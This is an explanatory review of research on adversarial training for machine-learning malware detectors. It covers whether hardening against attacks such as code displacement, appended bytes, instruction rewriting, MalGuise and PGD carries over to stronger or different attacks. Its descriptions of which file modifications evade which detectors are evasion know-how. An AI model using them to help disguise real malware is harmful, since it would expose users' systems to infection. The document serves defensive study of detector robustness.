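# Do adversarially trained malware detectors withstand modifications and attackers they were not trained on?

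## What is a hardened malware detector, and what would it mean for its robustness to generalize?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as encrypting files for ransom, stealing passwords or giving an outsider control of a computer. Antivirus programs of the 1990s recognised it mainly by signatures, which are patterns from samples that analysts had already collected. Signatures fail on malware that nobody has collected yet, and *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of roughly 59.6 million new samples of Windows malware in the first three quarters of 2022. Vendors and researchers have therefore turned to machine learning. They train a model on many thousands of programs labelled "malicious" or "benign" to learn a rule that should also cover new ones.

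An attacker can change a malicious file without changing what it does when it runs, and can keep changing it until the detector classes it as harmless. Such a change is called a functionality-preserving modification. A common defence is adversarial training, or hardening. The defender modifies malware in advance, looks for versions that the detector misses, and trains the detector to recognise them. This often works well against the modifications used in training. It is less clear whether it also works against modifications and attackers absent from training, and the answer depends a good deal on what "absent" means.

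### How a static detector scores a program

A static detector examines a file without running it, whereas a dynamic one monitors the program as it runs in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The detectors discussed here are static. Lucas, Pai and colleagues note in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* that real products combine several kinds of analysis, but that static analysis often comes first and an attacker has to get past it in any case.

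Some static detectors work directly on raw bytes. The one that appears most often in this literature, MalConv, is a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a file. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, but a higher number doesn't mean more of anything, so the network first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, called its embedding. It then slides a window along the file, keeps the strongest responses wherever they occur, and turns them into a single score between 0 and 1.

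Other detectors work on features that software extracts from the program beforehand. Drebin, a scheme widely used for Android apps, records whether an app has particular features, such as permissions, system calls and network addresses, as a row of ones and zeros. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 10,000 most informative entries of that row; a smaller scheme, RAMDA, has 379. Several Windows detectors use the program's control-flow graph, in which each node is a block of instructions and each edge is a route that execution can take from one block to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) converts the whole file to a picture and gives it to an image-recognition network.

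In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the problem space, which contains real programs, from the feature space, which contains the rows of numbers that represent them. A feature mapping converts a program into its numbers. Reversing this mapping is easy for images, because an attacker can change the pixel values directly. It is generally impossible for software, because different programs can share one feature vector and many vectors correspond to no program. An attacker who wants to add one feature may also have to add others, because a new system call needs valid parameters and imported code around it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the detector's score.

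A detector raises an alarm when a file's score exceeds a threshold. *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Barak and colleagues, 2018) used the simplest threshold, 0.5. Most later studies base the threshold on how many false alarms a user would tolerate. They score a set of benign files and set the threshold so that only a fixed share of them, often 1% or 0.1%, score above it. A stricter limit requires a higher threshold, so the detector misses more malware. In the tests of Ling and colleagues, MalConv caught 99.2% of unmodified malware when false alarms were limited to 1% of benign files, and 86.5% when the limit was 0.1%. A higher threshold also makes the attacker's task easier, because the malware's score doesn't have to fall as far.

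### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make a detector's errors on the training programs as small as possible. Adversarial training adds a second demand, which Lucas and colleagues write as follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\lambda\max_{x'\in P(x)}L\big(f(x',\theta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a program and y its true label. The detector f, with parameters θ, gives the program a score, and the loss L is large when that score is badly wrong. The right-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified program. In the left-hand term, the perturbation set P(x) contains every version x′ of the program that a given attacker could produce, and the inner maximum picks the one on which the detector does worst. The weight λ, commonly 0.5, balances the two terms. The outer minimum represents training, which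 adjusts θ until even the worst versions give a small loss.

The defender chooses P(x), the set of modified inputs that the inner maximum ranges over. For images, this is conventionally every picture whose pixels differ from the original by no more than some small amount. Programs have no comparable convention, because changing a single byte can stop a file from running, while carefully rearranging thousands of bytes can leave its behaviour intact. The defender therefore usually defines P(x) by a list of modifications and a limit on their use, but a malware author can also make changes that are not on the list.

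The other is that nobody computes the maximum. An attack searches P(x) for a bad case, and the loss it finds cannot exceed the true maximum and may be well below it. The gap widens when training uses a weaker attack to save computing time. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through their training data with a full-strength attack, at an average of 4,424 seconds per program, would take about 31 years of computing. So they capped the training attack at between one and ten rounds of changes per file, but allowed up to 200 rounds in the tests.

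Studies also differ in how often they generate attack samples for training. Lucas and colleagues generated theirs against the current state of the detector as it learned. McFadden and colleagues ran a new attack in each of 15 rounds. Li and colleagues ran the attack on real program files only once, against the undefended detector, and stored the results. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, use the term "adversarial re-training" only for the simpler practice of adding samples from an attack to the training data.

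A detector's robustness would generalize to new attacks if it also withstood modifications outside the perturbation set used in training. If an attacker stays within that set, and the training attack searched it thoroughly, a low training loss is good evidence of robustness, at least on the training programs. The detector may still fail on new programs, an effect called robust overfitting in image models. The training objective gives no guarantee against modifications outside the set. Any robustness to them is a by-product of training, and only a test can establish it.

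### The attacks

Instruction replacement (IPR) rewrites code in place without changing what it computes or making the file larger. It substitutes an equivalent instruction, reorders instructions that do not depend on one another, or swaps the registers (the processor's small storage cells) that a stretch of code uses to hold its values.

Code displacement, or Disp, moves a block of instructions to another part of the file, connects it to the code around its old position with jumps, and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect. A budget limits how much the file can grow, typically to between 1% and 5%. According to *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), both IPR and Disp came from methods for protecting software, which shuffle code to make it harder for an intruder to reuse.

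The appended-bytes attack is called Kreuk, after its first author. It adds bytes at the end of the file or in unused gaps, where the processor never executes them, so the program runs as before. To choose the bytes, the attack uses the gradient of the detector's loss to calculate which changes would raise the detector's error most.

MalGuise, an attack by Ling and colleagues, modifies call sites, the points where a program calls a function. It moves the call elsewhere, surrounds it with instructions that have no effect, and adds jumps to it and back. The program still makes the same calls in the same order, but its control-flow graph gains blocks and connections. A tree search selects the sites and needs only the detector's score, or even just its verdict.

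For Android, Pierazzi and colleagues cut working pieces of code, called gadgets, out of benign apps and transplant them into malware, which gives the malware benign-looking features. The malicious part keeps working because the attack only adds code. Several later attacks also use such gadgets but choose them in different ways. One is a greedy method derived from Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, called APG in some studies and PK-Greedy in others. EvadeDroid uses random search, and REPLICANT uses a model that learns by trial and error which gadget to add next.

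Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the numbers that the detector receives, rather than the program itself. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and after each step it brings the result back within a fixed limit. Li and colleagues, whose detector works on images of files, set that limit at 2 or 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the individual features that most influence the score. Bostani and colleagues limit how many features it can change.

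All of these except PGD and JSMA are meant to yield programs that run. PGD and JSMA yield feature vectors, which may not correspond to any program. A defender can still train on such vectors, and even on broken files. Lucas and colleagues also used a perturbation they call Greedy, which overwrites the most influential bytes of a file without regard to its structure. The resulting files are useful for training but do not run, so they are no threat in themselves.

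How reliably the other attacks preserve behaviour has to be measured, because a success rate that counts broken programs overstates the danger. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio and Coull, 2020) describes the two usual methods for attacks on Windows files, which are to change only areas the program does not use or to run each variant in a sandbox and discard the failures. Kreuk and colleagues compared the behaviour of their files before and after the change and found it identical. Ling and colleagues ran a tenth of the successful variants in a sandbox and compared their sequences of system calls with those of the originals. Because malware may behave a little differently on every run, they first measured how much the same sample varied between two runs and allowed for that difference. By this test, over 91% of the MalGuise variants kept their behaviour, against 39 to 51% for an attack built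 from IPR and Disp. Lucas and colleagues found and repaired a bug in the IPR and Disp code that could occasionally change the same bytes twice, which may partly explain the low figure.

### Six ways a test can differ from training

"Unseen attack" can mean at least six things, and a detector may pass a test on one and fail on another.

The mildest change is in the attack's strength. The attacker uses the same kind of modification but may, for example, grow a file by 5% when training allowed 1%, or run the attack for 200 rounds instead of five. A larger growth limit expands the perturbation set, while extra rounds mostly let the attacker search it more thoroughly.

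Switching to a different family of modifications is a more drastic change. A detector trained on appended bytes may face rewritten instructions, and the two perturbation sets may share almost nothing except the original program. Attackers can also combine families. If a defender trains on appended bytes and on rewritten instructions, but never on both in the same file, an attacker who applies both to one file produces a file that belongs to neither training set. The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of families.

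The search strategy can change while the perturbation set stays the same. A greedy attack tends to find the same few weak points, and a detector can learn to cover those while leaving others open. McFadden and colleagues insist on separating the strategy from the capability set, the finite list of modifications it chooses from, because when a new attack changes both, nobody can tell which change made it succeed. They therefore give every attack they compare the same gadgets, 3,143 of them for the Drebin features.

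The capability set can also grow, because new benign apps keep appearing and each may supply gadgets that the defender never had. This growth beyond the training set is capability drift. It resembles a change of family but is usually smaller, because the new gadgets work the same way as the old ones and differ only in the features they add.

The last difference is adaptation, where the attacker takes the hardened detector itself as the target.

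Experiments often change several of these at once. When a detector hardened with MalGuise is tested against PGD, the family and the search both change, the attacker gains full access to the model, and the attack no longer has to produce a program. A failure in such a test is real, but it is hard to attribute to any one of these changes.

### How far an attacker adapts

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary builds after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Studies of malware detectors vary in how closely they meet this standard.

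At the lowest level, the attacker takes stored samples that fooled an earlier detector, or a substitute the attacker trained, and submits them unchanged, which is not strictly adaptation. This takes little effort and may be common in practice, but it is a weak test of a hardened detector that has trained on very similar files.

At the next level, the attacker reruns a known attack on the hardened model. The modifications and search procedure stay the same, but every choice now depends on the hardened model's scores. Lucas and colleagues test this with a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model and its gradients. A black-box attacker can do something similar by submitting variants and observing the model's answers, but has less information.

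At the highest level, the attacker studies how the defence works, finds what it leaves uncovered, and designs a new search or modification to exploit it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defences' developers had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of work cannot be automated. This limits what a standard test can show, since a detector can withstand every attack in a toolbox and still be evaded by someone who spends a month studying it.

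*Obfuscated Gradients* also recommends an intermediate measure, which is to run many attacks and count a sample as a failure if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of the samples, with no overlap, the detector fails on 60%.

### How to measure robustness

An operator who accepts false alarms on 0.1% of 10,000 benign files sets the detector's threshold so that exactly ten of them score above it. If 950 of 1,000 unmodified malicious programs also score above the threshold, the detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%.

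An attacker now modifies the 950 detected programs, and 190 of them fall below the threshold. The attack success rate (ASR) is 190 out of 950, or 20%. The detector still catches the other 760, so its robust accuracy is 80%. The two figures add up to 100% only because both are calculated over the same 950 programs. If robust accuracy also counted the 50 programs the detector missed before the attack, it would be 760 out of 1,000, or 76%.

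Suppose the defender hardens this detector and resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%. It now detects only 600 of the 1,000 unmodified programs, and the attack gets 60 of those through. The ASR has halved to 10%, but the hardened detector catches only 540 programs under attack, compared with 760 for the old one. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the TPR.

The example also shows why ASRs from different detectors are hard to compare, since each is calculated over a different set of detected malware. Li and colleagues make the comparison fair by attacking only the programs that all their detectors catch. This leaves samples of between 54 and 541 programs, depending on the month and the threshold, made up of the malware that was easiest to recognise. ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. McFadden and colleagues count a success only if it comes within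 twenty submissions to the detector, and an attacker allowed more would score higher.

Bostani and colleagues also correct for the starting point, because some detectors resist an attack fairly well before any hardening. They divide the gain in robust accuracy by the gain that was still possible. A rise from 20% to 60% is 40 points out of a possible 80, so it counts as 50%. A rise from 80% to 90% also counts as 50%.

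## Does training against one kind of modification protect against stronger versions of it, or against other kinds?

The most detailed evidence comes from Lucas and colleagues, who hardened the same detector in several ways and ran the same attacks on every version. Such experiments are still uncommon. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, points out that few studies have used modified malware for defence, and that existing ones generated their training and test samples with the same attack, so they cannot show how a detector would cope with a different one. Rullo cites one exception, by Zainab and colleagues, who found that hardening helped in some cases but did not protect consistently against diverse attacks.

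### How Lucas and colleagues set up the comparison

Lucas and colleagues began with a MalConv network trained on VTFeed, a collection of 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared in 2020. The programs came from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. A program counted as malicious if at least 40 products flagged it and as benign if none did, and the rest were left out. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, MalConv caught 96% of the malware in the test set.

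IPR and Disp work only on programs that a disassembler can turn back into instructions, which excludes packed files, whose code is compressed or encrypted. An earlier study prepared 200 suitable programs. Lucas and colleagues prepared 126,009, because a detector trained on many variants of a few programs could memorise the parts that never change. Each training batch held four original programs and four modified ones. A full pass through the training data took 55,000 batches and lasted between one and ten days, even with more than 140 processes generating samples in parallel.

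In each round, the IPR and Disp attacks go through every function of a program once and try modifications. Both attacks are guided, meaning they keep a change only if it shifts the program's embedding in roughly the direction that increases the detector's error.

Lucas and colleagues tested on 100 malicious programs that were not in the detector's training data and that the original MalConv had caught with high confidence. They ran every attack five times because the attacks involve chance. They reset each hardened model's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 0.1% of benign files. With 100 test programs, one percentage point is about one program, so small differences mean little.

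Lucas and colleagues ran the Disp and Kreuk attacks with limits of 1, 3 and 5% on how much a program could grow, and they usually report the average of the three results. Against the original detector, Disp succeeded on 90% of the programs, Kreuk on 84% and IPR on 26%.

### Stronger versions of the same modification

For Disp, training on small changes alone protected almost as well as training on small and large changes together. When the training samples had grown by no more than 1%, Disp attacks succeeded on 20% of the test programs, averaged over all three growth limits. Adding samples with the two higher limits lowered this only to 16%. Training on small changes alone also harmed ordinary detection slightly less. After a full pass, the detector caught 95.5% of unmodified malware, compared with 95.0% after training with all three limits.

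The result was similar but weaker for the Kreuk attack. Training at 1% growth lowered its average success from 84% to 30%. Lucas, Lin and colleagues later gave separate figures for each growth limit in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. Against the most robust Kreuk-trained detector, the attack succeeded on 19% of programs at 1% growth, 37% at 3% and 50% at 5%, compared with 65%, 90% and 95% without hardening. This detector's performance on unmodified malware matches that of a model trained only at 1%. If it is that model, its protection extends to attacks five times as large but weakens as the attacks grow.

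Training on larger Kreuk samples did not solve the problem. When the training data included samples at all three limits, the detector caught only 17% of unmodified malware, down from 96%. Attacks then succeeded on 94% of the test programs. Even IPR had this success rate, up from 26% before any hardening.

The threshold explains this odd result. The detector no longer separated malicious from benign programs well, so keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold that most malware did not reach. Many test programs were probably below it before the attack changed them. Lucas and colleagues count every program that ends up below the threshold as a successful attack, apparently including those the hardened model would have missed anyway. Some of their other success rates may therefore be slightly too high, particularly for models that became much worse at detecting unmodified malware.

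A low cap on the number of training rounds did less damage than one might expect. These are the results for Disp after a full pass of training, with up to 200 rounds in the test:

| Rounds per training sample | Average time per sample | Disp attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No hardening | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 seconds | 30% |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 16% |
| 5 | 63 seconds | 13% |
| 10 | 101 seconds | 9% |

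One reason is that most Disp attacks on the original detector succeeded within a single round, so a 200-round attack is not twenty times as strong as a ten-round one. For IPR, one round of training lowered attack success from 26% to 18%, and ten rounds lowered it to 7%. Extra rounds help with IPR because it includes several kinds of rewriting, and a function that goes through several rounds can accumulate a mixture of them.

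Most of the robustness also appeared early in training. The attack's success had fallen to 21% after 10,000 batches of Disp samples, and the remaining 45,000 batches lowered it only to 14%. Those later batches mainly repaired the damage that the early training had done to ordinary detection, which rose from 89.8% after 10,000 batches to 94.8% after the full pass.

All of these training samples came from guided attacks. Lucas and colleagues also tried applying the same modifications at random, which takes less computation but gave little protection. Training on random Disp changes lowered the success of guided Disp attacks from 90% to 78%, whereas guided training with the same cap of five rounds lowered it to 13%. Training on randomly appended bytes lowered Kreuk's success from 84% to 79%, whereas guided training lowered it to 30%. Training on random IPR changes made no difference.

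The random and guided samples come from the same perturbation set, so a detector can be trained on plenty of displaced code and still fail against displaced code that an attacker has selected to fool it. Random sampling gives a very poor estimate of the inner maximum in the training objective. It also saves little time, since guided Disp and Kreuk samples took at most 12 to 20% longer to generate, and guided IPR samples took less time than random ones.

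### From one family to another

Lucas and colleagues also tested each attack on detectors trained against a different one. The table shows the attack success rates after a full pass of training. The IPR and Disp rows are averages over models trained with one, three, five and ten rounds. The Kreuk and Greedy models were trained on changes to 1% of the file. The last column shows the share of unmodified malware that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

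| Trained on | IPR attack | Disp attack | Kreuk attack | Unmodified malware caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No modified samples | 26% | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| IPR | 10% | 81% | 83% | 95% |
| Disp | 15% | 14% | 65% | 95% |
| Kreuk | 16% | 66% | 30% | 90% |
| Greedy | 22% | 67% | 54% | 86% |

Training on an attack gives the best protection against it in every column. Protection against attacks not used in training varies. Disp training protects against IPR nearly as well as IPR training does, but IPR training leaves Disp at 81%. Disp training helps somewhat against Kreuk, and vice versa. IPR training has almost no effect on Kreuk.

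Lucas and colleagues suggest that Disp and Kreuk are linked because both produce an unbroken run of bytes optimised to lower the detector's score. Disp fills the gap it leaves in the code with do-nothing instructions, choosing those that most mislead the detector. Kreuk adds its run at the end of the file, and its bytes need not form instructions. A detector that has learned to give less weight to these runs in one place may also give them less weight in another.

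Results for different numbers of training rounds give some support to the idea that Disp training protects against Kreuk because both attacks use filling. One round of Disp mostly moves code, and later rounds improve the filling, so protection against Kreuk should appear mainly in the later rounds, and it did. Averaged over the stages of training, Kreuk still succeeded on 79% of programs after one-round Disp training, but on 55% after ten-round training. Protection against IPR was already visible after one-round training, when IPR succeeded on 19% of programs, and ten-round training lowered that to 13%. Lucas and colleagues suggest that moving code is similar to the rewriting that IPR does.

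IPR rewrites code in place, so its changes are scattered and many bytes cannot change at all. IPR training samples therefore never contain the long runs of freely chosen bytes that make Disp and Kreuk so effective. After ten rounds of IPR training instead of one, Disp's success rate fell slightly, from 88% to 82%, but Kreuk's rose from 80% to 89%.

The asymmetry may also arise because IPR is a weak attack. It fooled the original detector only about a quarter of the time, so the detector already classified most IPR samples correctly and could learn little from them. Lucas and colleagues note that Disp samples evade detection far more often and so cause larger updates to the network. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because IPR is both the weakest of the three attacks and the one that differs most from Kreuk. But similarity between attacks does not seem to explain all of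 the results, since training on Kreuk, which never changes a program's code, lowered IPR's success to 16%, about as far as training on Disp did. Perhaps training on any strong attack makes the detector rely less on a small number of bytes, which would help against every attack to some degree.

How much Disp training protects against Kreuk also depends on the detector. Lucas and colleagues repeated the IPR and Disp training with AvastNet, a similar network that reads only 512 kilobytes of a file, and concluded that the same trends held. In the AvastNet figures they published later, Disp training cut IPR's success from 47% to 26%, but Kreuk still succeeded on 87% of programs at 1% growth and 99% at 5%, compared with 98% and 100% before hardening. A defender could therefore not have counted on the drop from 84% to 65% seen with MalConv. AvastNet's smaller input may explain the difference, since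 the same number of added bytes takes up a larger share of what the network reads.

### Training on files that do not run

Lucas and colleagues designed the Greedy perturbation to test their explanation that Disp and Kreuk training work by exposing the detector to optimised bytes. If this is right, the bytes alone should be enough, with no need to check whether the modified program still runs. For training, they let Greedy overwrite up to 1% of each file.

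The resulting detector had never trained on a working attack, but all three attacks became less successful against it. The Kreuk attack's success rate fell the most, from 84% to 54%. However, the detector caught only 86% of unmodified malware, ten percentage points less than before. Training on greedy changes to 3 or 5% of the file reduced detection of unmodified malware so much that the attacks became more successful, as had also happened with the larger Kreuk samples.

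In their later paper, Lucas and colleagues turned this into a much better method, called GreedyBlock. It works as follows:

1. Choose a share of the file to change, at most 3%, and divide it into between one and five blocks.
2. Use a technique called integrated gradients, which estimates how much each byte contributes to the score, to find the most influential positions for those blocks.
3. Fill the blocks with random bytes.
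4. For up to ten steps, use the gradient to push the embeddings of these bytes towards a larger error, and replace each byte with the real byte whose embedding is closest.

The blocks imitate the unbroken runs in Disp and Kreuk files. Lucas and colleagues also modified only one program in each batch, instead of half, to protect ordinary detection. They trained for up to three passes and added dropout, which randomly sets part of a network's input or internal signals to zero during training so that the network cannot depend on a few of them.

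The best GreedyBlock detector caught 96% of unmodified malware, the same share as the original detector. IPR succeeded against it on 10% of programs. Disp succeeded on 5%, 10% and 16% at the three growth limits, and Kreuk on 8%, 15% and 17%. The highest success rate against it was 17%, whereas Kreuk succeeded 71% of the time at the highest limit against the most robust detector trained on Disp alone. It also did better overall than a detector trained on all three attacks. Training the GreedyBlock detector took about 11 days of processor time, compared with roughly 117 for the Disp-trained detector.

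This is the strongest result in either paper for transfer between kinds of modification, but the tests were narrow. Lucas and colleagues attacked the GreedyBlock detectors with IPR, Disp and Kreuk, and had designed the method with two of those attacks in mind. The only other test altered between one and five bytes in a file. None of 214 such attempts fooled the best GreedyBlock detector, but only one had fooled the original detector, so the test was too easy to show much. Lucas and colleagues did not try attacks that change a file's headers, insert whole sections from benign programs or rearrange function calls as MalGuise does.

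Lucas and colleagues trained 375 detectors with different settings, attacked all of them and reported the one with the lowest worst-case attack success rate. They used the same three attacks and the same 100 programs to choose this detector and to measure its robustness, so part of its lead may be luck, and its settings may not suit other attacks. A smaller trial with AvastNet also produced a robust detector, although its worst-case attack success rate is 29% in the paper's text and 12% in the accompanying table.

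### Changing the numbers and changing the program

IPR, Disp, Kreuk and Greedy all change the bytes that MalConv reads. Li and colleagues compared two attacks that are much less alike. PGD alters only the representation of a file that their detector receives, while MalGuise alters the program itself.

Li and colleagues' detector, AdvDA, is built for malware that changes over time. Every month it trains on a fixed set of older labelled programs and 500 recent ones, and it learns to represent both groups the same way. They hardened it for five successive months and tested each version on malware from the following month. Some versions trained on modified copies of both the old and the new programs, and others on modified copies of only the new ones.

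The table below averages their results over the five months and false positive rates of 0.5, 1 and 2%. For PGD, it shows the version that resisted PGD best, which was trained on modified copies of both groups.

| Trained on | PGD attack at 8/255 | MalGuise attack | Unmodified malware caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No modified samples | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
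| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new programs only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

The PGD column shows that protection against small modifications did not extend to larger ones of the same kind. Against the detector trained at 2/255, only 3.2% of PGD attacks succeeded at that same limit, but 75.9% succeeded at 8/255. Two other ways of training at 2/255 did even worse, with 86.7% and 99.9% of attacks succeeding at 8/255. Li and colleagues call this robustness overfitting. Training at 8/255 restored most of the protection, but that detector caught about nine percentage points less unmodified malware than the one trained at 2/255.

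A fivefold increase in file growth had done far less damage to the Disp-trained MalConv. A plausible reason is that a Disp attack with a higher growth limit adds more of the kind of content the detector was trained on, since each new byte is still one of the same 256 values. PGD at 8/255 moves pixels further than in any training sample, and it can do so across the whole image at once. The experiments also differ in their detectors, data and attacks, so it is unknown how much of the contrast this explains.

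Li and colleagues found that training against one family did not reliably protect against the other. PGD evaded both MalGuise-trained detectors every time, even at 2/255. Across all six PGD-trained versions, MalGuise succeeded on 10.2 to 15.0% of programs, compared with 12.9% without hardening, but these rates varied too much from month to month for the differences to mean much. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of protection to PGD making tiny changes all over the picture, whereas MalGuise makes larger ones in a few places.

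PGD evaded the detector 100% of the time at both limits, before and after MalGuise training, so any protection the training might have given against a weaker version of PGD would not show up in this comparison. More importantly, PGD does not produce a working program, so the result shows that the MalGuise-trained detector is fragile but does not identify any malware that could exploit this.

PGD training could do little to improve resistance to MalGuise, because the attack rarely succeeded even without it. When Li and colleagues ran the same attack on MalConv, it succeeded on more than 90% of programs. They attribute its low success rate against AdvDA to that detector's image-recognition network, which was first trained on ordinary photographs and responds mainly to broad patterns, so a few local changes have little effect.

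Detectors of this type may still be easy to fool with other modifications. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors, none of them adversarially trained, under attacks that overwrite part of a file's header or insert new content, sometimes megabytes of it. It scored robustness from 0 to 1, based on how well detection held up as the changes grew. An image-reading network of the same design as the one in AdvDA scored 0.01, MalConv scored 0.18, and a model that used expert-designed features scored 0.80. The image network was trained differently from AdvDA's, but its score suggests that AdvDA's resistance to MalGuise may be specific to MalGuise.

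In an earlier experiment, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested malware detectors against AIMED, an attack that modifies real programs. The original detector classified 76.3% of the modified programs correctly. Retraining on AIMED's own samples raised this to 95.2%. Retraining on samples from PGD, which works on feature values, raised it to only 76.8%, and retraining with MoEvA2, which also works on feature values, lowered it slightly. A weak attack cannot explain why PGD training failed to help, because the original detector misclassified almost a quarter of the modified programs.

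Training with Greedy and GreedyBlock succeeded even though their samples don't run either. The difference may be how closely the samples resemble those of the attack. A GreedyBlock file is broken, but it contains real bytes in the kind of contiguous block that Disp and Kreuk produce. PGD samples contain small numerical shifts unlike anything AIMED or MalGuise does to a program. If this is right, a training sample doesn't have to work as a program, but it has to resemble the attack's output in the form the detector processes.

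### Adding features and removing them

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, had already found a sharp boundary of this sort in a small experiment on Android apps. Their data listed the permissions of 398 apps, half of them malicious, as ones and zeros. They trained a network on samples from one gradient-based attack and tested it against that attack and eleven others.

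Most of the attacks only add features. Podschwadt and Takabi treat additions as safe because an app can usually request another permission without losing any of its functions. Other attacks remove features that point to malware, and some of these also add features. Removal is harder in practice because the malware's author has to find another way to achieve the same effect, so Podschwadt and Takabi included these attacks mainly for completeness.

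| Attack | What it changes | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The training attack | Adds features | 100% | 7.8% |
| JSMA | Adds features | 100% | 27.5% |
| MalGAN | Adds features chosen by a generative network | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| Alternating | Removes and adds in turn | 100% | 25.5% |
| Removal | Removes features that indicate malware | 100% | 100% |

Training on one attack protected well against JSMA, which also adds features and uses gradients to choose them. It protected much less against MalGAN, which adds far more features and does so in a different way, and it did not protect at all against an attack that only removed features.

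The alternating attack, which both adds and removes features, succeeded on only 25.5% of the samples, but this figure overstates how safe the detector is. An attacker who can do both could just remove features, and would then succeed every time. The alternating attack did worse because its fixed procedure kept returning to additions, which the detector had learned to handle.

The test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, and the attacks changed rows of numbers without producing working apps. But the gap between 27.5% and 100% is too large to be sampling error. Podschwadt and Takabi concluded that only adversarial training, of four defences, gave significant robustness, but that it worked best against the attacks used in training and might not protect against unknown ones. They also warned that a defence might make a model more vulnerable to some future attack.

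### Which differences training can bridge

These experiments suggest that robustness carries over when the training samples already contain what the new attack relies on. Disp samples contain both relocated code and optimised filler, so Disp training helps against IPR and, at least with MalConv, against Kreuk. IPR samples contain no filler, and IPR training leaves a detector vulnerable to both stronger attacks. Similarly, training an Android detector only on samples with added features does not prepare it for samples with missing features.

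The same idea explains why robustness carries over to some stronger attacks more easily than to others. More rounds and moderately larger files mostly let the attacker make more of the same kinds of change, so training on versions of an attack that take less computation is a reasonable way to save computing time. The evidence for this covers file growth of up to 5%, not attacks that insert megabytes. A larger PGD limit allows different kinds of change, and robustness collapses. Training on random modifications fails for a different reason, since they are the right kind of change but seldom the particular changes that fool the detector.

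This account is easier to apply after a test than before one. It would not have predicted that Disp training would help MalConv against Kreuk but do almost nothing for AvastNet. MalGuise would be a better test because, like Disp, it relocates code and adds instructions that have no effect. If shared ingredients are what matter, a detector trained on Disp should resist MalGuise fairly well. Neither Lucas and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran that test, so a defender has no good basis for assuming that Disp training protects against even this seemingly similar attack.

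## Does training on several kinds of modification at once cover their combinations?

A defender who knows of several modification families can train on all of them. An attacker then gains little by switching from one known family to another, but may still gain by applying two to the same file.

### Union and composition

Suppose an attacker has two families of modifications, A and B. If the attacker can use either family but not both, the perturbation set is the union of the two separate sets. If the attacker can apply A and then apply B to the result, the set is their composition:

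$$P_{\text{union}}(x)=P_A(x)\cup P_B(x),\qquad P_{\text{comp}}(x)=\{x'' : x''\in P_B(x')\ \text{for some}\ x'\in P_A(x)\}$$

If each of two families can produce ten variants of a program, there are 20 versions modified by one family and 10 × 10 = 100 modified by both. If the order matters, reversing it may give another 100. With a third family of ten, there are 30 single-family versions and, even ignoring order, 1,300 that use two or three families. Single-family training samples therefore represent a smaller share of what the attacker can produce as families are added.

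The danger from combinations depends on how the modifications' effects on the detector's score add up, not just on how many combinations there are. Suppose a malicious file scores 10 points above the alarm threshold, modification A can lower the score by at most 7 points, and modification B by at most 6. Neither evades detection alone. If their effects add, the two together lower the score by 13 points and the file evades detection. If both exploit the same weakness, the second may contribute almost nothing, and the detector still catches the file. Separate tests of A and B give the same results in both cases, so passing them is not evidence that the detector withstands the combination.

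Some training sets already combine closely related modifications from the same family. IPR, for example, builds up mixtures of rewriting over several rounds. Lucas and colleagues suggest that these mixtures explain why longer IPR training gave modest protection against Disp, whose success rate fell from 90% to 76% in the best case.

### Training on IPR, Disp and Kreuk together

Lucas and colleagues also trained one MalConv detector on all three of their attacks, dividing the modified samples evenly among them. IPR and Disp ran for up to five rounds, and Kreuk could enlarge a file by up to 1%. Each modified sample came from only one attack.

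Dividing the samples among the three attacks approximates training on the union, which would mean running all three on every program and keeping the most damaging result. Dividing them takes about a third of the work, but a program may get an attack that has little effect when another would have fooled the detector.

| Attack | Success before hardening | Success after training on that attack alone | Success after joint training |
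|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disp | 90% | 9% | 14% |
| IPR | 26% | 7% | 13% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 30% | 21% |

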